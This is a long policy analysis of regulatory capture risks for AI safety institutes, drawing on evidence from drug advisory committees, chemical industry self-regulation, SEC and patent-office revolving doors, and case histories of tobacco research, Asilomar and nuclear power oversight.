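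Yew and Judge's example from Europe is stronger because it involves the text of a law. Google responded to an early draft of the EU's AI Act by asking lawmakers to clarify that it didn't cover open-source software. The final Act exempts open-source systems, but not if they are put to prohibited or high-risk uses or must meet the Act's transparency rules, so Google got less than it asked for. Universities and small developers also had reasons to want an exemption. The two texts show that the Act included part of what Google asked for, but not that lawmakers added the exemption because Google had asked.

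### Testimony and public comments

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analyses about 15 hours of testimony from all six of the US Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings, held in 2023 and 2024. Leach found three recurring ideas: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop its development, and that American companies building AI are serving American values. In Leach's view, industry witnesses introduced these ideas, senators adopted them, and the ideas made strict regulation seem foolish or unpatriotic.

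Leach writes that witnesses "overwhelmingly" represented the technology industry, but the paper's list of 21 witnesses doesn't support this. Leach classifies eight simply as tech industry, three as both industry and research, and two as having left the industry. Industry's share is 38% to 62%, depending on who is counted. The choice matters because former employees may well testify against the companies they left. The eight include the heads of three small firms that work on AI-generated voices and deepfakes, whose interests may differ from OpenAI's. The list is better evidence that some groups were missing, such as trade unions, which had no representative even though AI's effect on jobs was already a major public concern.

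The evidence that senators took their ideas from industry is mixed. In the first hearing, OpenAI's Sam Altman said that AI might one day help to cure cancer but couldn't yet. In the second, Senator Richard Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses", without Altman's qualification, which fits Leach's account. But Leach also quotes both Senator Cory Booker and Nvidia's William Dally saying that the AI genie was out of the bottle, and Booker said it in the first hearing, while Dally didn't testify until the third. The biggest claim about AI's benefits, that they could be worth $14 quadrillion, came from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who had signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Leach also coded the transcripts alone, so no second reader checked the themes.

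American agencies often publish a proposed rule or a list of questions and invite the public to comment, which lets researchers compare companies with everyone else. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) gathered 2,664 substantial comments on 40 such requests about AI and used language models to extract the evidence each one cited. They wanted to see whether companies were overwhelming regulators with technical material, the danger Wagner described.

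In their data, companies cited less evidence than most other groups. For comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as companies did. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as companies. Companies were not unusually likely to cite their own work. Of the 779 organisations, 38 accounted for 55% of self-citation, and these included more civil society groups than companies.

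Tran and colleagues conclude, reasonably, that companies don't seem to capture regulators by supplying information through public comments alone. But a citation count misses valuable information that only companies have, such as a developer's description of an unpublished test of its own model. Companies may also leave the formal arguments to their trade associations, which cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did. The "business" category also covers every kind of company, most of which don't build advanced AI.

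Because civil society groups cite many kinds of source, Tran and her co-authors also describe them as "honest brokers" who widen the range of options that regulators consider. This reading is generous, since the data don't record which policies a comment supported or how it used its evidence, and a campaigner can cite many sources that all favour the same side.

### Whether a body without regulatory power is safer

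Tech Policy Press' *From Safety to Innovation* points out that AI safety institutes' need for access to companies' models makes fears of capture hard to resolve. Still, the institutes might seem mostly safe from capture, since most of them can't fine a company or block its products. If an institute has no power worth capturing, close contact with companies should bring it a lot of knowledge at little risk.

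A company has less reason to spend money influencing a body that can't punish it, and an institute's mistakes do less direct damage than a regulator's. A company's engineers may also tell institute staff about problems they would hide from an inspector, because the staff aren't preparing a case against the company.

But an institute's testing decisions can matter as much as a regulator's orders. Suppose an AI model has a 5% chance of completing a dangerous task on each attempt. If the institute lets it try once, it will probably fail. If it makes 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Somebody has to decide how many attempts are realistic, and a former lab engineer might sincerely think one is enough. The institute could then truthfully report that the model failed to complete the task. Decisions about which risks to test, how much help to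 give the model and what score counts as dangerous can have similar effects.

These choices can also outlast the test, because a legislature that later wants binding rules will probably start with existing tests and standards. Companies that had shaped those measurements would have less need to fight the law. Some of Wei's interviewees feared this kind of agenda-setting, in which companies help choose how governments measure safety.

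Companies also benefit from a favourable finding before any law exists. Yew and Judge warn that an institute's role can shift from making AI safe to persuading the public that companies' own arrangements are good enough. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* similarly treats the testing agreements that the American institute signed with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 as a sign that industry had persuaded the government to be led by its expertise. The agreements don't prove that, because an institute without legal powers would have needed them even if it had been independent of industry.

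An institute without power is also easier to influence, because it depends on companies' goodwill for access. A legal right to test models would reduce this dependence, even if the institute still couldn't ban anything.

### Why access doesn't prove influence

Critics often point to how much contact companies have with officials. Wei and his co-authors cite figures showing that industry hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023 and accounted for 77% of the meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials registered that year, so other groups had much less access. But officials writing rules for AI companies would meet them often whether or not the companies had captured them, so we can't tell from the meetings alone whether they had.

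The same is true of moves between government and industry. Some of Wei's interviewees mentioned Cédric O, a former French official known for criticising the technology industry. He co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption in the EU's AI Act that would have benefited it. His financial stake appears to have changed his mind, though someone could consistently want to restrain American tech giants and protect a French start-up. Even if the stake did change his mind, that wouldn't show that his lobbying affected the law.

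Research on public comments also suggests that agencies often acknowledge comments without acting on them. Tran and colleagues describe a study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments from well-resourced groups and then rejected them, perhaps to protect themselves in court. Other studies, however, have found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules.

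Good evidence of influence would include what officials intended before a company contacted them, what the company requested, the later drafts and some record of why officials changed them. Ideally, researchers would compare this with a similar decision on which the company had no access or took no position. A change that officials made against the advice of their own experts, and with no new facts, would be much more suspicious than one that corrected an error. To call the influence capture, researchers would also have to show that it harmed the public. That is difficult when people disagree about what regulation is for, and Wei's interviewees named 14 different goals for it.

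Even this method would miss the most successful agenda-setting, because a rule that nobody thought of proposing has no drafts. Failing to find influence is therefore only weak evidence that there was none.

Safety institutes could make the question easier to answer than legislatures can. An institute could file its test plan with an outside body before discussing it with the developer, and keep drafts of its report from before and after the developer's comments. Comments that mostly fixed mistakes would support close contact, while comments that mostly softened conclusions without adding evidence would give critics a much better example than any in the published studies.

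## Statistical studies from medicines, chemicals and finance

Older industries have long public records, which AI safety institutes lack. American drug advisers vote in public, chemical plants have to report what they release, and court dockets list the government lawyers on each case. Researchers have used these records to test whether experts with company ties vote differently, whether voluntary programmes change how companies behave, and whether officials are lenient with future employers. Researchers could not assign ties or programme membership at random, so the people and companies that had them may already have been different from the rest.

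### Votes on drug advisory committees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often asks a committee of outside experts to vote on a drug before deciding whether to approve it. Federal rules bar members from meetings that could affect their financial interests, according to GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), but the agency has let many experts with ties to drug companies vote. An expert who takes consulting fees from a drug's maker (the sponsor) is in much the same position as an AI researcher who advises a government while holding shares in a lab.

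*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) examined the transcripts of 221 meetings held between 2001 and 2004. At 73% of them, at least one voter had disclosed a financial conflict. To see whether these ties affected votes, the study took 76 meetings with a yes-or-no question about a particular drug and compared members with and without ties at the same meeting, who had seen the same evidence. This comparison was possible only where members disagreed and some of them had ties, which left 11 meetings for ties to the sponsor and 18 for ties to a competitor.

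*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) used far more data, covering 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. It also separated members with ties only to the sponsor from those who also had ties to its competitors. In the table, a figure above 1 means that members with the tie supported the drug more than members without it.

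| Financial tie | Lurie and colleagues: relative chance of voting for the drug | Pham-Kanter: relative odds of voting for the sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor, with or without others | 0.74 (plausible range 0.39 to 1.39) | – |
| Sponsor only | – | 1.49 |
| Sponsor and competitors | – | 1.16 (not significant) |
| Competitor | 1.20 (plausible range 1.12 to 1.28) | No detectable bias |
| Seat on the sponsor's advisory board only | – | 4.97 |

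Odds ratios look more dramatic than the probabilities behind them. The New York Times' *Doctors' Magical Thinking About Conflicts of Interest* (2014) restated Pham-Kanter's figures as probabilities. Committee members overall had a 52% chance of voting for the sponsor, compared with 63% for those with ties only to the sponsor and 84% for those who sat on the sponsor's advisory board but not on a competitor's.

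The two studies seem to disagree about sponsors, but Lurie and his co-authors had so few usable meetings that they could easily have missed a bias of the size Pham-Kanter found. They also found that members with money in a rival company were 20% more likely to vote for a drug, which is odd because these members would seem to gain by voting against it. They suggest, among other explanations, that any tie to a drug company may be a sign of a friendly attitude to the industry, which would be close to what Kwak calls cultural capture. But Pham-Kanter didn't find the same pattern in her larger sample, so it may have been peculiar to those 18 meetings.

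The main doubt about Pham-Kanter's own result is whether the tie or the opinion came first. A company will naturally invite doctors who already think well of its drug to join its advisory board, and they might have voted for the drug without being paid. A government choosing a panel should worry either way, because a panel of people the company likes is slanted even if the money changed nobody's mind.

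### Whether excluding experts with ties changes the result

Lurie and his co-authors also recounted the votes without the members who had ties. This made the result less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings, more favourable at 8 and no different at 4, but it never turned a majority for the drug into a minority, or the reverse. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed*, the FDA's supporters took this as proof that its conflict-of-interest policies were working, even though some of the agency's leading critics had done the study.

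This result is unsurprising. A typical panel had about 13 voters, and in Pham-Kanter's data about 13% of the people at a typical meeting had a conflict, or fewer than two people on a panel that size. If each of them is 11 percentage points more likely to vote for the sponsor, together they add an average of about a fifth of a vote. They can therefore change the outcome only when the vote is very close or many more members than usual have ties.

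Members with conflicts do occasionally change the outcome of a vote. At a 2005 meeting on three painkillers, after the period that Lurie's team studied, members who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for members without conflicts. Without the first group's votes, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market. Recounting votes without conflicted members also can't correct for what they said in the discussion, which may have swayed colleagues without ties. Lurie's team looked for signs of this and found that panels with more conflicts weren't significantly more favourable to drugs.

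Congress later created something closer to a real test by passing a law that effectively excluded experts with conflicts. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (Cooper and Riskind, 2019) found that the average expertise of committee members then fell sharply and that members became more likely to vote for approval, the opposite of what the law's supporters would have expected. The drugs under review may also have changed over the same years, so the law may not be the only cause. The paper also found that members' expertise and other characteristics explained their votes better than their financial ties did. Ties had a weak positive relation to votes for approval under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, and a negative relation under a broader definition.

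Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand reviewed 18 studies in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* and called the evidence on members' votes mixed. The evidence was much clearer for people who speak in the public part of the meetings. Speakers with financial ties had 3.0 to 6.1 times the odds of testifying in a drug's favour. Some of them probably speak because the company brought them. Lurie's team counted 47 cases in which a sponsor had flown a speaker in, and at least 32 in which a group that appeared to represent patients had taken money from a company with a stake in the meeting. An AI safety body that carefully vets its members could still have this problem with its witnesses.

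### Companies that join voluntary programmes

The best-studied voluntary safety programme is Responsible Care, which the American chemical industry's trade association launched in 1989. Thousands of people had died in an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The association required all its members to adopt ten principles and more than 100 management practices.

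King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, point out that the programme required certain practices but set no targets for results. A company had to reduce its waste continually, for instance, but it chose the amount, and could in principle comply by using less office paper. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Companies assessed themselves, no outsider checked their reports, and the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

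King and Lenox then measured what the companies did, using the toxic release reports that large American plants must file with the government. Their data covered 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from its size and type of product. Companies with higher emissions than expected were more likely to belong to Responsible Care. Members improved no faster than non-members, and in the main analysis they improved more slowly. That difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies.

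The first finding is an example of adverse selection, in which a programme attracts the least desirable participants. A dirty company gains more than a clean one from a respectable label, because activists, regulators and courts are more likely to act against it. After an accident, it can show a judge that it was following accepted practice. If outsiders can't tell which members are making an effort, the label becomes what King and Lenox call a "smoke screen". Adverse selection is different from moral hazard, in which companies make less effort after joining because nobody is checking.

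Adverse selection is worse than the cheap signals that the theory of signalling describes. Take the earlier example, in which 300 out of 1,000 companies were committed to safety, but suppose that uncommitted companies want the cover badly and join with probability 0.90, while committed ones don't need it and join with probability 0.60. Then 180 committed and 630 uncommitted companies join, so an observer should believe that a member is committed with probability

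180 / (180 + 630) ≈ 0.22.

Joining has become a reason to trust the company less.

Dirtier companies may have had better motives for joining, though. Some may have joined because they had the most to learn from other members. Large and well-known companies were also more likely to join, presumably because the industry's bad name hurt them most. King and Lenox also mention that members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

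### Pollution and accidents

The companies that joined Responsible Care may have been the ones that found it hardest to cut pollution, in which case a plain comparison of members with non-members would make the programme look worse than it was. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) tries to correct for this with instrumental variables, which are factors that affect whether a plant's owner joins but shouldn't affect the plant's pollution in any other way.

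One of their examples is Dow Chemical. If local politicians pressed Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, Dow would have to do some of what Responsible Care requires anyway, so it would be more likely to join. Joining would also bring its Louisiana plant into the programme. Nobody has pressed Dow to clean up that plant, so if its pollution then differs from that of similar plants, the programme is probably the reason.

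With data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. That is about four years of progress for the average plant, which was cutting its pollution by 4% a year. The exact figure is uncertain. An earlier version of the paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, found no reduction in pollution relative to plant size and, in only some of its analyses, a rise of 7% to 9%. The method would also wrongly attribute pollution to the programme if Dow responded to pressure in New Jersey by moving dirty production to Louisiana. But neither version found evidence that the programme made the average member cleaner.

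The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached a very different conclusion about safety in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, which applied similar methods to accidents at 2,963 plants over the same years. Their main estimate was that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69%. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimate was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The larger estimate depends on the assumption that pressure over pollution made companies join but didn't directly affect their accidents, and a company under such pressure might well improve its safety too. Even the smaller reduction would save about $180 million a year.

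A programme without penalties could plausibly reduce accidents but not pollution, because accidents hurt the company itself while pollution mostly hurts other people. An explosion destroys the company's own plant and kills its own workers, so a manager who learns how to prevent one has a strong reason to do so. If that explanation is right, voluntary AI programmes should do best at problems that hurt the developer directly, such as the theft of its models, and worse when the harm falls on others or the safe choice means launching after a rival.

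### Outside checks and outside sanctions

King and Lenox concluded that a programme like Responsible Care probably needs penalties, and that "informed outsiders" should impose them. An outsider has less reason to protect a member, but must know enough to spot a company that is only pretending to comply. The nuclear industry's equivalent programme had the backing of a regulator that could shut down a plant.

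The chemical industry partly followed this advice, and from 2005 it required members to get certificates from independent auditors. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) covered 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on accidents. Both studies could have missed a modest effect, especially the second, because accidents are rare.

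Still, these results suggest that auditors alone can't fix a voluntary programme. An auditor can only hold a company to the programme's standard. If that standard requires only a waste reduction plan, a company with a plan and a great deal of waste may pass. Certification also doesn't penalise companies that fail, so someone else has to. King's later view, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, is that successful programmes often use independent checks but also rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation to discipline members.

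The chemical industry's experience suggests that the independence of the White House accord's auditors will matter less than whether the accord defines failure and whether a company that fails loses anything.

### Officials who leave for industry

Economists have two hypotheses about how officials behave when they hope for a job in the industry they oversee. The rent-seeking hypothesis is that they go easy on companies to win favour. The human capital hypothesis is that they are strict, because companies want to hire people who know the rules thoroughly and have shown they can apply them well. Researchers have found evidence for both.

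The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, loses many of its lawyers to private firms that defend companies against it. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31% left for private law firms. For each case, the researchers looked at how much money the SEC won, whether criminal proceedings followed, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive.

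One study found that SEC lawyers who later joined the firms that most often fought the SEC had been tougher than their colleagues. When a lawyer's future employer did more SEC work than three-quarters of the others, rather than a middling amount, damages were 28% higher, and criminal proceedings and charges against the chief executive were each about 7% more likely. The results held up when the researchers adjusted for education, experience and the likelihood of leaving, which is some evidence against the explanation that more able lawyers both win more and get better jobs.

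They also found a few signs of favouritism. Lawyers at the Washington headquarters who later joined specialist firms were less likely to have cases that involved criminal proceedings. Damages were lower when the defence firm employed more former SEC lawyers, though these firms did no better on the other two measures. This second result suggests that influence may sometimes come from old friendships after people leave the SEC, rather than from job-hunting before they leave.

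The study's biggest gap is that it begins when the SEC files a case, so it misses companies the SEC never charged. Michael Smallberg of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, told The New York Times that his group had found contacts between current and former staff "long before an investigation got to the litigation stage". POGO's *Dangerous Liaisons* counted more than 400 former SEC employees who filed almost 2,000 notices between 2001 and 2010 that they planned to represent someone before the agency. The count shows how common such contact is, but doesn't measure its effect. In *Revolving Elites*, Cox and Thomas (2019) judged the research on SEC staff inconclusive.

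There is better evidence of favouritism among patent examiners, who decide which inventions get legal protection. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked more than a million American patent applications to the examiners who judged them and to the law firms that later hired some of those examiners. Examiners granted between 12.6% and 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them.

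This study is unusually convincing for two reasons. The patent office assigns applications within each technical specialty more or less at random, so examiners can't easily pick out good applications from firms they like. Each examiner also deals with many firms, so the researchers could compare how the same person treated a future employer and other firms. This means that examiners who are generous to all applicants wouldn't produce the result.

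Several other findings suggest that examiners favoured firms because they wanted jobs there, rather than favouring and later joining firms whose work they honestly respected. Examiners were also lenient towards firms in the same postal district as their future employer, where they presumably might have applied. The favouritism was strongest in years when firms were hiring. Examiners who later left were lenient towards firms near their old universities, where they tended to look for work, while examiners who stayed in government were not. Other inventors cited the patents granted to future employers 21% to 27% less often, which suggests those patents were worse. Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that none of this requires an explicit deal.

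The lawyers and the examiners may have behaved differently because their work was not equally visible. An SEC lawyer fights a few large cases in open court, where a weak performance would put off any future employer. An examiner makes many small decisions that supervisors hardly check, and the firm that benefits from a generous decision may also be hiring. The studies also made different comparisons, since deHaan and his co-authors compared lawyers with one another, while Tabakovic and Wollmann compared how each examiner treated different firms. Someone could be strict in general and still lenient towards a favoured firm. Tabakovic and Wollmann describe research by Elisabeth Kempf that found this pattern among credit analysts, who gave somewhat better ratings to companies that later hired them but were more accurate than their colleagues overall.

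### Officials who come from industry

Most of the debate about AI safety institutes is about people who move in the other direction, from companies into government, but there is much less research on them. deHaan and colleagues included a small test comparing SEC lawyers who had previously worked for private law firms with those who hadn't, and found no systematic difference in their case outcomes.

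This is mildly reassuring, but the test covered only 195 pairings of a lawyer with a case. If half of these involved lawyers from private firms, and the SEC charged the chief executive about half the time, then by a standard calculation the study could reliably detect only gaps of about 20 percentage points or more. The lawyers had also come from law firms, which serve many clients, rather than from the companies on trial. A former Anthropic researcher who tests an Anthropic model has a much closer connection to the company involved.

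The drug committees are in some ways a better comparison, because their members judge a particular company's product while they have a tie to that company. But their ties were mostly current, such as consulting fees and shares. A researcher who has left a lab and kept their shares is in a similar position. A researcher who has sold them is more like the SEC lawyers. Researchers have found no bias among those lawyers, but they haven't looked very hard.

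### What carries over to AI

The AI industry has far fewer companies than the industries in these studies, which makes a voluntary programme very hard to evaluate. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that in concentrated industries nearly every company joins such a programme at about the same time, which leaves no comparison group. Six of the largest AI companies signed the White House accord on the same day. If their behaviour improves next year, the accord might be the reason, but so might new laws, customers' demands or fear after a bad incident.

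The revolving door is probably also more dangerous when there are few companies. A patent examiner who wants a job can choose from many law firms and might favour a handful of them. Someone who tests frontier models for a government has perhaps half a dozen obvious future employers and tests the products of most of them. Whether this makes testers lenient depends on whom the labs want to hire. Labs need people who are good at finding flaws in models, so a tester could build a career on harsh and accurate reports. But a tester's smaller choices, such as how many attempts to give a model, are nearly as hard for outsiders to see as an examiner's.

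Pham-Kanter found that ties to several companies seem less harmful than a tie to one, but this applies only partly to AI. The finding makes sense when a committee is judging a single product, because a member with money in both the sponsor and its rivals has little reason to favour either. It would also apply to an AI adviser asked whether one company's model is safe to release. It wouldn't apply if the question were whether to regulate all frontier models, because the companies would then share the same interest, and investments in several of them would only increase the adviser's stake.

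AI also has no settled measure of safety. King and Lenox could show that Responsible Care's members weren't improving faster than nonmembers only because a law required plants to report their emissions in pounds, and they thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries. AI companies report test results, but the tests change from year to year and a model can pass one without being safe. Without a measure like the emissions figures, adverse selection is hard to detect, because nobody can tell which companies were less safe when they joined.

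Even with a good measure, an institute would struggle to collect enough cases. Suppose its testers normally pass half the models they test, but those who hope to join the developer pass 57.5%, a bias about as large as the one among patent examiners. Detecting that gap reliably would take roughly 700 verdicts from each group, which an institute issuing 50 verdicts a year would need about 28 years to collect. It would have to set its conflict-of-interest rules without proof from its own records, and a report that it had found no evidence of bias would be very weak evidence that there was none.

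The effect of scarce expertise is easier to predict. When the FDA lost its experts with conflicts, it could look for replacements in medical schools across the country, and its panels still became less expert. Lurie and his co-authors thought it could do better, since 7 of its 16 committees kept the share of appearances by members with conflicts to 20% or less. An AI institute has far fewer places to look, so if it turned away everyone who had ever worked at a lab, it would probably lose more expertise than the FDA did. The SEC study gives it little reason to do so. The case is much stronger for turning away people who still have a stake in the company they would judge.

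## Case histories from tobacco, genetics, nuclear power and aviation

Votes and emissions records can show whether industry ties mattered on average, but not how insiders dealt with one another or why outsiders believed them. Four older initiatives have much fuller histories. Cigarette makers set up a research committee in 1954, and geneticists restricted their own experiments in 1974 and 1975. American nuclear power companies began inspecting one another after an accident in 1979, and in 1997 airlines, manufacturers and unions joined their regulator to reduce fatal crashes. The useful questions in each case are who joined, what they could lose, who checked them, what changed and how people judge the result now.

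### The Tobacco Industry Research Committee

In December 1953 the presidents of five American cigarette companies met to plan a joint response to research linking smoking with lung cancer. They agreed that none of them would compete by suggesting that one brand was less risky than another, according to the Department of Justice's brief in *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States*, which summarises a court's later findings. On 4 January 1954 they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in newspapers across the country, calling people's health "paramount to every other consideration in our business" and promising research by scientists "of unimpeachable integrity". The new Tobacco Industry Research Committee would pay for the research.

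The plan owed a lot to the publicist John W. Hill. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* describes how he convinced the companies that they would do better to support science than to shun it. The committee then hired the geneticist Clarence Cook Little as its scientific director. Little had founded the Jackson Laboratory in Maine, served as president of the University of Michigan and run the charity that became the American Cancer Society. His deputy, Robert Hockett, was a less reassuring choice. According to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*, he had been the first scientific director of a foundation that the sugar industry created to fund research supporting its position.

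The companies could lose most of their business if the public accepted that cigarettes caused cancer. Little could lose only his reputation, and only once the question seemed settled. He had spent much of his career studying inherited cancer in mice and thought heredity explained a great deal about the disease, so he may well have believed most of what he said. The committee funded university scientists, many of whom did respectable work on how cancer develops, but much of it was not about whether cigarettes caused the disease.

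In 1955 Little told a television audience that nobody had found any cancer-causing agent in cigarettes or their smoke. A federal judge concluded half a century later that the companies had documented a large number of them by then. No outsider could have corrected Little, because the evidence was in the companies' files.

Doubt that smoking caused lung cancer was easier to defend in 1954 than it looks now. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, Judge Gladys Kessler (2006) found that scientists reached no consensus until the Surgeon General's report of 1964. But *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* describes a 1957 study group, with members from the American Cancer Society and the National Cancer Institute, which concluded that smoking was a cause of lung cancer "beyond a reasonable doubt". Tobacco companies kept calling for more research. In a 1972 memo that SourceWatch reproduces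 from the court's opinion, an industry publicist described nearly 20 years of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it".

Kessler's findings followed a nine-month trial with 84 live witnesses and almost 14,000 exhibits. She ruled that the companies had conspired for more than 50 years to deceive the public, in most but not all of the ways the government alleged. They had used the committee's successor, the Council for Tobacco Research, and a set of special accounts to pay for research that their lawyers directed and expected to be favourable. They then cited the results without mentioning who had funded them. The Department of Justice wrote its summary of the case as the winning side, but the companies didn't contest any finding of fact on appeal. The D.C. Circuit upheld the manufacturers' liability in *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2009). The companies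 had already dissolved the council under a 1998 settlement, and Kessler's ruling stopped them from rebuilding it under another name, according to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?*.

Nobody can measure how much the committee delayed action. Cigarette consumption per American adult dipped in 1953 and 1954 and then climbed until 1963, but advertising and addiction would have kept many people smoking even without Little. He made the industry's doubts sound like a scientist's. A company doesn't need an eminent person to lie if it can pick one who already holds the opinion it wants.

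The National Cancer Institute later invited tobacco companies to join its Tobacco Working Group, which planned research into a less hazardous cigarette. This arrangement was closer to today's AI safety institutes. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* reports that the companies were invited because they knew things about the product that the institute didn't, and because they would have to make any safer cigarette themselves. Supporters of insider participation in AI make almost the same arguments. Smokers never got a safe cigarette, and Kessler found that the companies sold "light" brands as less harmful while knowing that these did not meaningfully reduce risk.

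Public health officials gave up on partnership with the tobacco industry. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* dates the change from 1995, when researchers first published studies of the companies' internal documents. One document, a 1989 plan written for a large British-based company, showed that the companies knew voluntary agreements didn't work but promoted them to keep binding rules away and improve their standing with governments.

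Tobacco is an extreme case because a cigarette company can't remove the main danger of its product and still have much to sell. An AI company can often fix a fault and launch the model a few weeks later, so it has less reason to fear an honest finding.

### The Asilomar conference

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA, and some worried that they might create a dangerous microbe by accident. In July 1974 *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, asked scientists to postpone two types of experiment until the hazards had been evaluated. One type could give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and the other used DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer. The 11 signatories were among the leaders of the field and included James Watson, who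 helped discover the structure of DNA, and Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the technique.

The signatories stood to lose time in a very competitive field. But if everyone paused together, nobody fell behind a rival, so each laboratory gave up less than it seemed to. Joining the pause still signalled a greater sacrifice than most joint statements do, because the signatories were giving up experiments they were unusually well placed to do. Paul Berg, who led the group, had made a bigger sacrifice in 1971, when he put off an experiment with a monkey tumour virus after colleagues objected, even though other laboratories were free to carry on.

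*Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) describes how scientists from many countries met on 24–27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to discuss the hazards. They agreed to end the pause for most experiments and to match the precautions to the risk. Low-risk work needed only ordinary good practice, while riskier work needed sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that would die outside them. The scientists still wanted to postpone a few of the most dangerous experiments.

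These recommendations became the model for guidelines that the NIH issued in June 1976, and the agency could withdraw funding from an institution that broke them. American academics therefore faced an outside check that Little's committee never had, but private companies could choose whether to comply.

No known outbreak has started with a genetically engineered organism, and the NIH relaxed its rules in stages from the late 1970s. The precautions may have prevented an accident, but later experiments suggested that the danger had always been small. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that scientists can restrain themselves for a while, but it only weakly supports the claim that their restraint prevented harm.

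Critics mostly object that the organisers gave almost no one but scientists a say. Senator Edward Kennedy called the effort commendable but inadequate, because scientists alone had imposed the pause and lifted it. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT until a panel of residents had studied them. The residents let the work go ahead with a few extra conditions, which suggests that consulting the public needn't have led to a ban.

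The organisers also set aside biological weapons, although the Soviet Union was secretly building a weapons programme that would use the new genetics. They said little about commerce. The *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975) noted that the technique had no practical application yet but predicted important ones. Cohen and Boyer's universities had already applied for a patent on it in November 1974, between the letter and the conference, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976.

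The organisers of the Asilomar conference had a reasonable defence for leaving out weapons, patents and the ethics of altering life. They had four days and a technical problem they could solve, and a broader meeting might have agreed on nothing. The encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference* calls the meeting a watershed in the regulation of the technology but calls its broader implications "controversial".

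Most participants in the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA worked at universities or public institutes and had no financial stake in the result, though some would have had much more money at stake if it had been held two years later. This makes Asilomar a weaker precedent for a pause in AI development than it may first appear.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, the companies that ran American nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined. In *Hostages of Each Other*, the best-known account of what followed, Rees describes poor safety practices before the accident and considers the institute a major force behind the improvement after it.

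The title refers to what the companies could lose. Another meltdown anywhere in the country might have turned the public against every reactor, including the well-run ones, so careful companies had a strong reason to care how careless ones behaved.

The institute sends a team to each plant every couple of years, usually including engineers from other companies. The team watches the staff at work, examines records and gives the plant a grade. At an annual meeting, the institute's head tells the chief executives how their plants compare. An executive with a bad grade has to sit among peers who understand what it means and whose businesses he is endangering.

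The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations drew some of its staff from outside the companies it judged. Its first president, Eugene Wilkinson, was a retired admiral who had commanded the first nuclear submarine, and he hired many others from the nuclear navy. They understood reactors without having spent their careers at a power company. AI has no equivalent of the nuclear navy, since hardly anyone outside the AI companies has trained a frontier model.

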